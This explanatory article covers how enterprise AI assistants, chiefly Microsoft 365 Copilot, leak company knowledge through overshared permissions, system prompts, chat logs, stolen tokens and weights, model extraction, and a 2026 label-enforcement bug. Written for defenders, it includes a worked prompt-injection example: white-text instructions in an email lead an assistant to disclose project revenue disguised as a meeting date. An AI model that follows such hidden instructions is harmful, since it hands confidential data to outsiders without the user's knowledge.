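# How company AI assistants leak internal procedures and proprietary knowledge: overly broad access, stolen credentials and stolen models

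## Where an assistant keeps a company's knowledge, and how it gets out

A company AI assistant is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, connected to a company's files, mail or business systems so that staff or customers can ask it questions in ordinary language. A well-known example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and Teams. To be useful, an assistant needs material that describes how the company works, such as handbooks, price lists, old correspondence and rules that managers once passed on by word of mouth. Anyone who can read that material through the assistant, or who obtains the assistant's own records, also learns how the company works. Some leaks are caused by attackers, while others happen when an employee asks an innocent question and the assistant answers from a carelessly shared folder.

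### One question, from typing to answer

Brellow, an invented company, sells kitchen appliances and employs 600 people. Priya works on its customer service desk. A customer wants to return an oven forty days after buying it, and Priya asks the assistant whether she can give a refund.

She has already signed in, so the software can tie the question to her account. According to Microsoft, Copilot applies the same sign-in checks as the company's other Microsoft services, including a second proof of identity besides the password and any rules the company has set about which devices may connect. The account matters because files at Brellow carry permissions, which are rules that let a person or program open a file, mailbox or system. A document's access control list is the list of people and groups who may open it. The list for the returns handbook covers all staff, while the one for the folder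 about supplier margins covers six people in purchasing.

The assistant's model does not contain the returns handbook, so other software has to find the right page. This step, called retrieval, searches company documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes how it works in an email assistant. The software converts every message and attachment in advance into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way, finds the stored items whose numbers are closest, and gives their text to the model. Copilot searches only what the person asking has permission to open. Priya's question can therefore bring up the handbook but not the margins folder, provided that both access control lists are right.

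Brellow's IT team has also written a system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every question. It includes the rules that service staff may refund up to €300 without a manager's approval, that they should offer store credit first after thirty days, and that customers should not hear about the quarterly goodwill budget.

The model then receives the question, the retrieved passages and the system prompt as one long text and produces an answer. Brellow's engineers started from a base model, a general model that another firm had trained, and fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on a smaller set of examples, in this case four thousand old replies to customers. Both the original training and the fine-tuning adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

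To check when the customer bought the oven, the assistant has to look in the order system, which a different vendor runs. It does so with an access token (usually an OAuth token), a digital key that lets one service act in another on a user's behalf without a password. Priya clicked "allow" once, months ago, and the assistant has stored the token ever since.

The assistant tells Priya to offer credit and, if the customer refuses, to refund up to €300. The software keeps a copy of the exchange. According to Microsoft's privacy documentation, Copilot's record contains the question, the response and citations to the material behind it. For most uses, the record goes into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where the employer's retention policies apply to it, according to Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses*.

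### Five places where the knowledge sits

Brellow's internal knowledge is now in its connected documents, the system prompt, the stored chats, the weights of the fine-tuned model and, indirectly, the access tokens.

The documents are the largest of these stores and the easiest to read. Besides the returns handbook, they include a checklist for when the online shop fails, which lists the people to call and the system to restart first. They also include the pricing spreadsheet, from which a reader could work out Brellow's target margin and which competitors' prices it matches. These documents existed before the assistant, but the assistant makes their contents easier to find and understand. A curious employee no longer needs to know that the spreadsheet exists or what its columns mean, and can ask how the company decides on a discount.

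A system prompt is much shorter, but a good one condenses a procedure. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, gives the example in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* of a banking chatbot whose prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day and a user's loans to $10,000. OWASP advises developers never to count on the prompt staying secret, since a patient user can work out most of the rules by trying different requests and reading the replies. It also argues that the real danger lies in passwords stored in the prompt, or in limits that only the prompt enforces, rather than in the leaked wording.

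That seems right for the bank, where a separate system can refuse a transfer of $6,000 whether or not the customer has read the limit. It fits Brellow's refund rule less well, because the company wanted to keep the rule itself secret. A customer who knows that staff must offer credit first, and may then pay out €300, will turn down the credit. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list has a broader entry, "hidden context exposure", which, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, also covers the policy text and tool descriptions that developers give a model but don't intend users to see.

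Stored chats show how employees apply procedures in practice. A reader of Priya's history would learn the thirty-day rule and how she got round it for an angry customer, and the citations would point to the files worth looking for next. People also paste draft contracts, complaints and sometimes passwords into chats. The chats may then be sent to other companies. Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, sent transcripts of customers' chats with its assistant to an outside firm, Fireworks AI, for a feature that sorted them by type of use. Hackers broke into Fireworks and reached some of the transcripts. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the transcripts from the vast majority of affected workspaces had no label showing who had written them or where. Notion still told affected customers to replace any password they had pasted into a chat. Even without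 a label, the text of a chat can identify the company if it describes a pricing method and names the company's products.

Model weights are the hardest store to read directly, since nobody can open the file and find a refund rule in it. The knowledge comes out when someone questions the model. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model on its personnel files, including pay policies, and then lets an employee outside the personnel department use it. The model may reveal those policies to the employee, who could never have opened the files. Even a paraphrase gives away the policy. Someone questioning Brellow's model might learn when service staff usually gave in and how much they then paid, which no handbook records.

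An access token matters because of the systems it opens, though it contains no procedures itself. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) uses the wider term "secrets" for such digital keys, which let a person or an application enter a system and act there. With the token for Brellow's order system, a stranger could list every customer and the price each one paid, then work out the discount rules from the prices. An assistant needs a token for each connected system, so a thief who reaches its storage may find the keys to a dozen other systems.

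### Three ways out

Leaks often happen without an attack, because a legitimate user can see too much. The usual cause is oversharing, which means that permissions are wider than the owner intended or the work requires. In *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, written for Microsoft, Minasyan (2025) traces most oversharing to settings: sites open to the whole organisation, sharing options that default to "everyone", folders whose permissions no longer match those of the surrounding site, and files that lack a sensitivity label (a mark such as "confidential" that other software should respect). Minasyan gives no figures, and Microsoft sells tools for fixing these problems, but the mechanism is clear enough. Copilot is meant to show Priya only what she may open, but that doesn't protect the margins folder if someone at Brellow once shared it with all staff to save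 time before a meeting.

Leaks can also happen because the assistant is over-privileged, meaning it can read or do more than its task or its user's job requires. For example, it may search every folder through a single administrator's account. Fine-tuning can have the same effect when a company trains one model on several departments' files and gives everyone access to it. Microsoft has built a rule against this into one of its products.

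An outsider can also steer the assistant without signing in to it, by placing text where the assistant will read it and wording it so that the model treats it as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Bhatt and colleagues describe a case in which Bob, who cannot open any of Alice's files, emails her to ask her to suggest a day for a meeting. In white text on a white background, he adds an instruction to look up a certain project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. When Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply, the retrieval software searches her mailbox using Bob's email as part of the query and finds that the revenue is $7 million. The draft suggests 7 May, and Alice sees nothing odd and sends it.

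The example is invented, but it shows why the obvious defences struggle. A filter that scans outgoing text for revenue figures finds only a date, and Alice's review fails for the same reason. In August 2026, OWASP's contributors ranked prompt injection first on their list of risks for the third year in a row, even though fairly few incidents have been recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

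Thieves can bypass the conversation with an assistant and take its data store, tokens or weights, either from the company or from a supplier. Lilli, the internal assistant breached at the consultancy McKinsey, was the company's own system. Fireworks was a supplier with more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it found intruders using its internal credentials, and on 24 October intruders reached its development machines through a cloud provider that had been attacked the day before. The breaches exposed customers' secrets and datasets and, according to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, some incomplete model weights. Thieves of this kind may have little interest in how a company works, but they still get its knowledge. Fireworks connected its breaches to a wave of "LLMJacking", in which criminals steal tokens to run language models at the victim's expense. Greig cites cases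 in which the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day.

One way to steal a model is to copy its weights, which include whatever the model retained from fine-tuning. The thief can then question the model on their own computers for as long as they like, and no log at Brellow would record the questions. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says the safeguards on models whose makers publish the weights "can be bypassed". Someone with stolen weights could bypass the company's safeguards in the same way.

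A thief can also rebuild a model from its answers without accessing its weights, which is called model extraction. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks, describes how the attacker sends the model many questions, collects the replies and uses them to train a copy. Some attackers start with data similar to the target's training data, while others make up questions and refine them based on the replies. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six AI firms based in China had used model extraction on leading American models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

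Those campaigns sought to copy general ability. A copy of Brellow's assistant made in this way would reproduce the refund practice only as far as the questions had drawn it out, so copied weights are a more serious loss for a company's procedures. But attackers can also use questions to target the knowledge directly. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) counts attempts to recover training examples or prompts as forms of extraction, alongside the imitation of a model's behaviour.

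### Reachable, accessed, taken

How bad a leak is depends on how far the information got. Information is reachable if someone who shouldn't see it could have read it, accessed if such a person did read it, and taken if they copied it. Suppose Brellow's margins folder was open to all staff from March to June. The margins were reachable for those three months. If the assistant quoted them to Priya, she accessed them. If a colleague saved the spreadsheet to a memory stick and left for a competitor, he took them.

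Once someone has access, some kinds of knowledge are easier to take than others. A refund rule fits in one sentence, so anyone who reads it can remember it. A model's weights are of little use to an intruder who doesn't copy the file.

Reports of real incidents seldom keep to one of these words. Greig's report on Fireworks says hackers "stole" billing information and, a few paragraphs later, that hackers "gained access" to billing information and datasets. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, uses "compromised" in the headline and "accessed" in the summary for chats from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. It is also unclear which breach involved the datasets. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, drawing on Bloomberg, links the datasets and unfinished models to the intrusion in early October, whereas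 Greig mentions the datasets only after describing the one on 24 October.

Part of the trouble is that the facts emerge slowly. Fireworks' first notice reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets, but its November update confirmed access to both. Notion heard on 2 November that the intruders had reached a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test material. On 6 November Fireworks told Notion that the intruders "may have accessed" customer data, and two days later it confirmed which data. A newspaper could have reported any of these three accounts that week and quoted a company notice to support it.

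Reports of security flaws also cause confusion, because a researcher can prove that a product would expose a company's files without knowing whether anyone else ever tried to get them.

Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an article for lawyers, points out that attacks on AI systems may leave no reliable logs, and that the contract with the vendor may not oblige it to help an investigation. Model extraction is especially hard to spot because the attacker uses the system as its makers intended, only far more often. If Brellow's assistant ran on a vendor's servers and the contract gave Brellow no right to the logs, its managers might establish that the margins had been accessible but never learn whether anyone had seen them.

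## Microsoft 365 Copilot and files shared too widely

Companies that use Microsoft 365 usually keep their shared files in SharePoint, a system of internal websites, each with its own folders and permissions. Copilot searches these sites as well as the user's mail, chats and personal files. If someone carelessly shared a file too widely years ago, Copilot can therefore reveal its contents today to employees who shouldn't see them. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* calls oversharing the largest data security risk of a Copilot rollout, and a separate Microsoft deployment guide calls it one of the most common risks, but neither gives a figure.

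### How Copilot searches with the user's permissions

Copilot retrieves company data through Microsoft Graph, the shared interface Microsoft's programs use to reach a company's mail, chats and files. Microsoft calls this retrieval step "grounding". When Priya asks how Brellow sets its discounts, the app sends her signed-in identity along with the question, and Copilot searches using that identity.

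According to Microsoft, Copilot's access is always "scoped to the signed‑in user's permissions", so at Brellow it can search only the files that the person asking is allowed to open. If the head of purchasing asks the same question, the search also covers the supplier margins, and the same model writes a fuller answer.

The software can't tell, however, whether the person who set up a file's access control list meant to include Priya.

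### How permissions become too wide

Few site owners add colleagues one at a time. SharePoint lets them give everyone in a group the same rights, such as the right to read or edit. This saves a lot of work at a company with 600 employees, but an owner who checks a site's permissions may see the names of four groups and not know how many people are in them.

The widest built-in group is called "Everyone except external users". Every account that a company creates joins it automatically, including those of new interns. A "public" team site is open to the whole company, not to the internet. According to Microsoft, when the owner of a typical team site makes it public, this group can edit it by default, and nobody can change that default while the site stays public. A team leader at Brellow might choose this setting to avoid access requests, without realising that 600 people can now alter the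 files as well as read them. On a private site, an owner can still add the group by hand.

Sharing links can also expose files too widely. A company-wide link lets any colleague who follows it open the file, and an "anyone" link also works for people outside the company. These links are useful on the day of a meeting, but many never expire because nobody set an expiry rule, according to Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*.

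Folder permissions are harder to follow. A folder normally inherits its permissions from the site that contains it, and a file inherits them from its folder, so mistakenly adding all staff at the top of a site opens every folder beneath. An owner can also break the inheritance by giving a folder its own permissions, and later changes to the site's permissions then don't affect that folder. Suppose someone at Brellow shared the margins folder with all staff in this way, and the IT team later closed the purchasing site to everyone but the six buyers. The site's main settings would look safe, but all staff could still open the folder.

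Petri describes another cause, which has little to do with software. An employee moves to a new job in the company and still needs the old files "for a while", so the helpdesk leaves the access in place. Then another request comes in, and nobody removes the access. After a few such moves, a long-serving employee may be able to open more files than the managing director would expect.

### Why the size of the haystack stops mattering

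The following numbers are invented. Priya can open 20,000 of Brellow's files, and 5 of them, all about pay, were never meant for her. If she opens ten files at random each day, each has a 0.025% chance of being a pay file, so her chance of opening one is about 0.25% a day. On average she would wait 400 working days, more than a year and a half, before she opened one. In practice she would wait longer, because she opens the files she needs for her work, which are about ovens and refunds.

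Now she asks Copilot how Brellow decides on bonuses. A search by meaning compares her question with all 20,000 files and puts the closest first. Only five of the files are about pay, so one of them can easily come first on her first attempt. It might not if, for example, the file is a sheet of bare numbers with no headings. If Priya could open 200,000 files and still only five about pay, her daily chance of stumbling on one at random would fall to 0.025%, but her chance of finding one with Copilot would hardly change.

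Copilot can also expose sensitive data to employees who aren't snooping. In Petri's example, a finance analyst asks Copilot to summarise trends in pay and receives figures from a payroll bonus spreadsheet that she could always open but had never looked for.

SharePoint had search long before Copilot, so an employee who typed "bonus" might have found the same file. But she would have had to use the right word, open the results and make sense of them. Copilot finds a passage even when its wording differs from her question, and summarizes it in a sentence.

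### What customers and security firms have reported

In the best-known account, Business Insider reported in November 2024 that some companies had switched on Copilot and found that it could let employees read an executive's inbox or sensitive personnel documents. Some IT departments had chosen "allow all" for their personnel software because selecting individual users was too much trouble, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* (2024). A Microsoft employee who knew of the complaints described the result: "All of a sudden Joe Blow can see the CEO's emails."

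Best of AI's *Microsoft's Copilot has an oversharing problem* (2024), a summary of the same article, adds that some corporate customers postponed their rollouts. Windows Central quoted a Microsoft employee, perhaps the same one, as saying that Copilot worked "really darn well" at sharing things customers hadn't meant to share, such as salaries. Microsoft employees thought the problem could take years to fix.

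This is fairly good evidence that the files were reachable, because the source worked for Microsoft, which had the most to lose from the story, and the company published a guide to oversharing at about the same time. It is weaker evidence that anyone accessed them, since the published extract names no customer and describes what Copilot "can" let employees do. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Microsoft's competitor Salesforce, helped to publicise the story.

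More recently, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, told Fortune that the company had seen "many cases" in which AI agents revealed important information to employees who should not have had it (John, 2026, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*). Zenity monitors agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. If the claim is accurate, the information was accessed, not just reachable. But Bargury gave no number and named no company, and he was talking about agents in general, not only Copilot. Zenity's work gives it a good view of such incidents, but its business also depends on customers worrying about them, and it raised $125 million in August 2026 to sell this kind of monitoring.

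John's article opens with a fictional story from a comic video that Kyler Cheatham, a co-founder of a technology advisory firm, posted on TikTok on 1 December 2026. An employee named Brenda asks Copilot to help with her first-quarter goals, and it finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and advises her to plan around losing her job in February. Copilot could behave this way if the restructuring file were open to all staff, but the video is not evidence that it has.

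### Was the effort of searching a form of protection?

Microsoft says Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to see. The reported cases fit that description, except for attacks by outsiders and software faults, such as one in early 2026 that let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential. The complaints Business Insider reported were about careless permissions, not about Copilot ignoring them. Petri, whose readers work in IT, also calls the exposure a failure of data management and says IT departments share the blame.

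Bargury answers that companies never relied on permissions alone. The systems' designers assumed that "adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans", whereas agents "don't get frustrated or tired". On this view, a badly shared file at the bottom of an old site had some protection because finding it took hours, and Copilot removes that protection even though the file's permissions stay the same.

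The two sides agree about the facts, and Microsoft's own guidance accepts that Copilot makes existing access "far more visible and efficient". They disagree about whether the effort of searching ever counted as security. It was poor security against someone with a motive, such as a buyer about to join a competitor, who would have known what to look for and might have spent a weekend looking. But it worked quite well against the other 599 people at Brellow, who had no motive. Switching on Copilot therefore changes what employees are likely to learn, even though nobody has changed a permission. It also changes what a stranger is likely to learn from one stolen login, because they can ask Copilot about every document that the employee could open.

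Microsoft's argument is more convincing as advice on what to fix. Tighter permissions keep the file from Priya whether she uses Copilot, the search box or a link in an old email. The argument is weaker on who is to blame, because Microsoft also chose the default that gives all staff editing rights on a public team site.

### How common the problem is

Surveys indicate how worried companies are and how many files are shared too widely, but they provide much less evidence of actual leaks. In July 2026 CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, published a survey of 279 people who make decisions about IT, security or infrastructure at organisations that use Microsoft 365. According to CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026), 66% had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment over concerns that AI could expose confidential SharePoint data. Of all respondents,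 86% were in the United States and 28% worked in technology or software.

The figure combines companies that gave up on Copilot with companies that waited a few weeks to check their settings. Microsoft's count of paid Copilot seats rose from 15 million to 20 million in a single quarter of its 2026 financial year, although that was still less than 4.5% of Microsoft 365's users, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step in a Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), a guide by independent specialists. So many companies probably delayed buying Copilot and then bought it.

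Another of the survey's results has been reported in two ways. CoreView says that 73% of respondents are concerned that AI is already surfacing sensitive information inside their organisation. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) says that 73% of the organisations that had delayed or cancelled did so because of this concern. CoreView's version makes more sense, since the 66% that delayed or cancelled all did so, by definition, because of the risk of exposure. In both versions, the figure measures concern rather than incidents.

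The survey is more useful on why old permissions survive. It found that 63% of organisations put off or limit their reviews of who has access to what because the reviews take too long, and 46% struggle to get employees to complete them. CoreView sells a product for cleaning up SharePoint, so it benefits from these answers, but they match the causes that Microsoft and Petri describe. CoreView's *2026 State of AI in Microsoft 365* (2026), a separate survey of 500 IT leaders, found that 49% lacked a clear view of what had changed, who had access, or why.

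Security firms have also scanned their customers' files, which avoids relying on opinions. Varonis (2025) examined 1,000 organisations' systems and found that 99% had exposed sensitive data that AI tools could easily surface. Few companies, then, have no exposed data, but the figure might count an organisation with one misplaced file the same as one with a million. *2026 Microsoft Copilot Security Concerns Explained* (Stone, 2025), written for the vendor Concentric AI, reports that 16% of business-critical data is overshared, with an average of 802,000 files at risk in each organisation. Priya's five files in 20,000 are a small number by comparison.

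Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025) found that Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per organisation in the first half of 2025. It also gives an average of just over 3,000 user interactions with Copilot, or roughly a thousand records per interaction, which is plausible if a single customer spreadsheet counts as thousands of records. The total is weak evidence of oversharing, because most of the people asking may have been entitled to see the data.

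For IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM paid for the research and analysed the results. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that more than 20% of these organisations had a breach that targeted AI models or applications. Of that group, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Such controls include limiting access by job role and requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in.

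The 92% does not by itself explain the breaches, because only 40% of all 602 organisations said they used access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions meant the same thing, about 60% of the whole sample lacked the controls too, and the finding is the gap between 60% and 92%. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) lists further reasons for caution. Ponemon did not draw a random sample, respondents described their own organisations' failures, and IBM sells the kind of products that the results favour. The share with an AI-related incident rose from 13% the year before to 21%, but each year's study covers different companies.

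IBM's figures count attacks on AI systems, and the most common causes were compromised connections to other software and badly configured cloud services. They wouldn't normally include a problem like Priya's, such as an employee learning a colleague's salary from Copilot.

### Microsoft's order of repair

Microsoft advises companies to find the risky sites, hide them from Copilot, correct their permissions and then unhide them. Ke and Minasyan (2026) give the same order in *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a set of slides for customers.

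SharePoint Advanced Management, a Microsoft tool that comes with a Copilot licence, looks for sites with very large audiences, broken inheritance or no owner. Microsoft Purview looks for sensitive content. By default, its weekly check covers only the 100 most active sites, according to Minasyan, so it can miss old sharing mistakes, which tend to be on sites that nobody visits any more. A company has to set up a wider scan itself. Until August 2026, administrators could see which sites gave access to "Everyone except external users" but not which files. Microsoft's *New report on Everyone except external users* (2026) announced a list of the individual files.

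A setting called Restricted Content Discovery hides a SharePoint site's files from company-wide search and from Copilot's searches. It is quick to turn on and easy to reverse, and everyone who could open the files before can still open them directly. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, the setting doesn't cover employees' personal OneDrive storage or stop someone from opening a document in Word and asking Copilot to summarise it. On a site with more than 500,000 items, it may take over a week to work fully.

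It also originally let files from a hidden site turn up in a user's searches and Copilot answers if that user had recently viewed, edited or shared them. Microsoft began closing this gap in July 2026. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026), the change won't have a dramatic effect because it removes only a corner case. Employees may still notice it, since Microsoft warned customers that some files would vanish from users' results and that the Copilot buttons would disappear from hidden sites.

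Hiding a site from Copilot mainly hurts the people who need its files most. If Brellow hides the purchasing site, the service desk can no longer find supplier margins through Copilot, but neither can the six buyers who work with them all day. Microsoft cautions that hiding too many sites leaves Copilot with less to draw on and makes its answers inaccurate or incomplete. Office 365 for IT Pros gives nearly the opposite advice for the early weeks: hide any site in doubt and unhide it when someone shows a need. It concedes that too little access removes much of Copilot's value.

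The second approach seems safer for a new rollout, because an incomplete answer annoys a buyer for a week, but a company cannot undo the exposure of a salary list to 600 people. This argument weakens with time, since a company that never takes the next step is left with a worse assistant and the same bad permissions. Petri also recommends hiding obviously sensitive sites, such as those for personnel, finance and legal work, before running any scan.

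There are two stricter options. Restricted Access Control limits a site to a named group regardless of its other permissions, so people outside the group can't open even an overshared folder within it. According to Microsoft (2026), it has also applied to search results since late July 2026. People outside the group who had a good reason to open the files lose access immediately. In 2024 Microsoft also offered a blunter stopgap, which limited Copilot to up to 100 approved sites, the user's own mail, chats and files, and files the user had opened or received from colleagues. That could keep Copilot from using most of a large company's handbooks as well as its secrets.

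Correcting the permissions is the only step that removes the cause, and it is the slowest. Administrators ask each site's owner to review who has access, remove groups and links that are too broad, and fix folders whose permissions differ from the site's. In CoreView's survey, 63% of respondents put off or cut short this review. It also causes friction, because some employees will have relied on access that nobody intended to give them. At Brellow, someone in marketing may have used the margins spreadsheet every month to plan promotions, and will learn of the change when the link stops working.

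Once the lists are right, the company can unhide the site, and the buyers can use Copilot on its files again. Microsoft then recommends stricter defaults, such as switching off "anyone" links and restricting new business-critical sites to a named group. These defaults add a step whenever employees share something. Microsoft expects the problem to return anyway as people create files, join groups and send links, so it recommends repeating the check periodically.

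Correcting a folder's permissions doesn't remove what Copilot has already quoted from it. If Copilot told Priya a supplier's margin in April and the folder was closed to her in June, the answer stays in her chat history until she deletes it or a retention rule does. Brellow's administrators can at least use Purview to look through past questions and answers and find out whether Copilot gave the margin to anyone else.

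## Confidentiality labels that assistants did not respect

Even correct permissions don't help when an employee is allowed to open a file but the company wants the assistant not to use it. Suppose Martin, Brellow's head of personnel, is drafting redundancy letters by email. If Copilot summarises them, the summary stays in his chat history, and he may later paste it into a message without remembering where it came from. For such cases Microsoft offers another check, which applies after the permissions check.

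### How a label becomes a rule

The check combines a sensitivity label, such as "Highly Confidential", with a data loss prevention (DLP) rule, which automatically blocks marked or recognised content from being processed or sent. Brellow's administrator could write a rule in Purview that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. If Martin then asked about the redundancies, Copilot's search would still find the letters, because he has permission to open them, but the rule would keep their text out of the answer. Microsoft says a blocked item can still appear among the citations, so Martin might get a link to a letter but no summary.

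A confidentiality label may have no effect on Copilot unless a rule tells Copilot to skip files with that label. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators that a file can be marked "Highly Confidential" with no such rule in place. Some labels also encrypt the file and attach rights to it, such as VIEW, the right to read it, and EXTRACT, the right to copy its content. Microsoft explains that Copilot can check both rights before it returns any text.

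The rules also don't cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 1 January 2025 or files that a user uploads with a question. Until spring 2026, they didn't cover documents stored on an employee's own computer either, so Copilot could analyse them. Microsoft scheduled a fix for late March to late April, according to Techzine's *Copilot krijgt minder toegang tot gevoelige Office-documenten*.

The largest gap is probably unlabelled files, which a rule based on labels can't catch, as IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* points out. Microsoft plans a control that would keep unlabelled files and emails out of answers in Cowork, one of its newer Copilot tools, if software has already classified them as sensitive. It expects to release the control in January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026).

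### The Copilot Chat fault of early 2026

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential in two mail folders, even though customers had set up rules to prevent this. They first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

In service alert CW1226324, issued on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled messages in Sent Items and Drafts. Other folders did not appear to be affected. The Stack, which saw a log of the alerts, reported in *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* that Microsoft had found the error and begun deploying a patch within three hours of logging the problem.

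Few people noticed the alert until BleepingComputer, a technology news site, reported it two weeks later. The Stack suggests that Microsoft's bland wording was part of the reason. The first alert described Copilot Chat as "improperly summarizing email messages", and a busy administrator would not learn from this that a DLP rule had stopped working.

Microsoft started to deploy the fix within three hours, but it took more than two weeks to reach everyone. On 10 February Microsoft told customers that it was still rolling out the fix. It began contacting some of the affected users on 18 February, and a day later the fix had still not reached all customers.

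These two folders would have been the worst ones for Martin, because his unfinished letters would be in Drafts and his finished ones in Sent Items. Microsoft described the affected emails as written by the user, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could also read the rest of a thread, including messages from other people. That seems likely wherever a reply quotes the message it answers.

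A notice about the fault also appeared on an IT support dashboard run by NHS England, which oversees England's public health service, and implied that the fault had affected NHS systems. The NHS told the BBC that any drafts or sent emails Copilot had processed were visible only to their authors, and that the fault had not exposed patient data (Shrivastava, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*).

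TechInformed, a business technology site, noted that Microsoft's public alerts did not disclose when the error entered the software, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed. The Stack could not establish whether 21 January was the date of a faulty update or only of the first complaints, in which case the fault may be older. Microsoft also didn't answer The Stack's questions about whether any data had left customers' organisations. It classed the problem as an "advisory", which usually means a limited impact, according to Kurt Knutsson, who writes about consumer technology for Fox News.

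### Did anyone see too much?

Microsoft replied that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is probably correct, since the emails were in the user's own folders. Martin's colleagues could not have used the fault to read his letters, and the NHS said the same about its own staff.

Microsoft also said that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". That is true of the access controls but hard to accept for the policies, since the DLP rule was meant to keep labelled mail away from Copilot and failed. At most, the rule was still switched on in the administrator's settings. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* argues that Microsoft answered the wrong question, because customers had used the rule to limit what the AI could process, not what its users could read.

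The distinction matters most to a company that has made promises about AI. If Brellow's contract with a supplier had barred AI tools from processing the supplier's prices, the fault could have put Brellow in breach, even though only the buyer who wrote the emails ever saw a summary.

The fault was also hard for customers to detect. Someone noticed it in January, but many of those affected probably didn't, because Copilot shows no error message when a rule of this kind fails and simply answers as usual. Tony Redmond, an expert on these products who runs Office 365 for IT Pros, learned from a reader's comment that his own organisation was affected. By the time he tested it, the fix had arrived. He sent himself a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny", and Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content.

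Redmond thinks Microsoft should have caught the error, since confidential messages obviously end up in Sent Items and the test is easy. Customers can run the same test. Knutsson advises them to recheck their rules and search the audit logs for labelled emails that Copilot summarised. But they can do little to prevent such a fault. On 12 February a worried customer asked on Microsoft's support forum how vulnerable the protections were (Banerjee, 2026, *if emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*). Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator, replied that "nothing can protect your data from code changes", whether intentional or not.

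### Microsoft's test of four assistants

In May 2026 Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* compared Copilot with OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, Google's Gemini Enterprise and Anthropic's Claude Enterprise. The three rivals reach SharePoint through connectors, programs that use an access token to fetch a user's files from Microsoft 365. Testers gave each assistant a link to the same file and asked for a summary, then changed the file's protection and asked again. These were the main results as of 18 May.

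| State of the SharePoint file | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has no permission to open it | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| Sensitive content, no label | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it |
| Sensitive content, label, and a DLP rule blocking Copilot | Blocked | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it |
| Encrypting label, user may open the file | Reads it | Cannot decrypt it | Cannot decrypt it | Cannot decrypt it |
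| Encrypting label and a DLP rule blocking Copilot | Blocked | Cannot decrypt it | Cannot decrypt it | Shows a decrypted preview |
| Encrypting label that forbids extraction, file open in Excel | Blocked | Summarises it | Not applicable | Summarises it |
| Site restricted to a group that excludes the user | No access | No access | No access | Gives a rough summary from search data |

Permissions worked in nearly every case, because Microsoft's servers check them when an outside assistant requests a file. Restricted Content Discovery, the setting that hides a site from searches, also worked much the same for all four assistants, including the exception it then had for files the user had recently worked with.

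All three rivals read a labelled file, but the data loss prevention (DLP) rule applied only to Copilot. A policy that covers Copilot can't cover anything else, and Microsoft lists both sensitivity labels and DLP as unsupported for ChatGPT Enterprise. The result is still a useful warning, because Brellow's administrator might label the margins spreadsheet, block Copilot from it and assume that no AI assistant could now read it.

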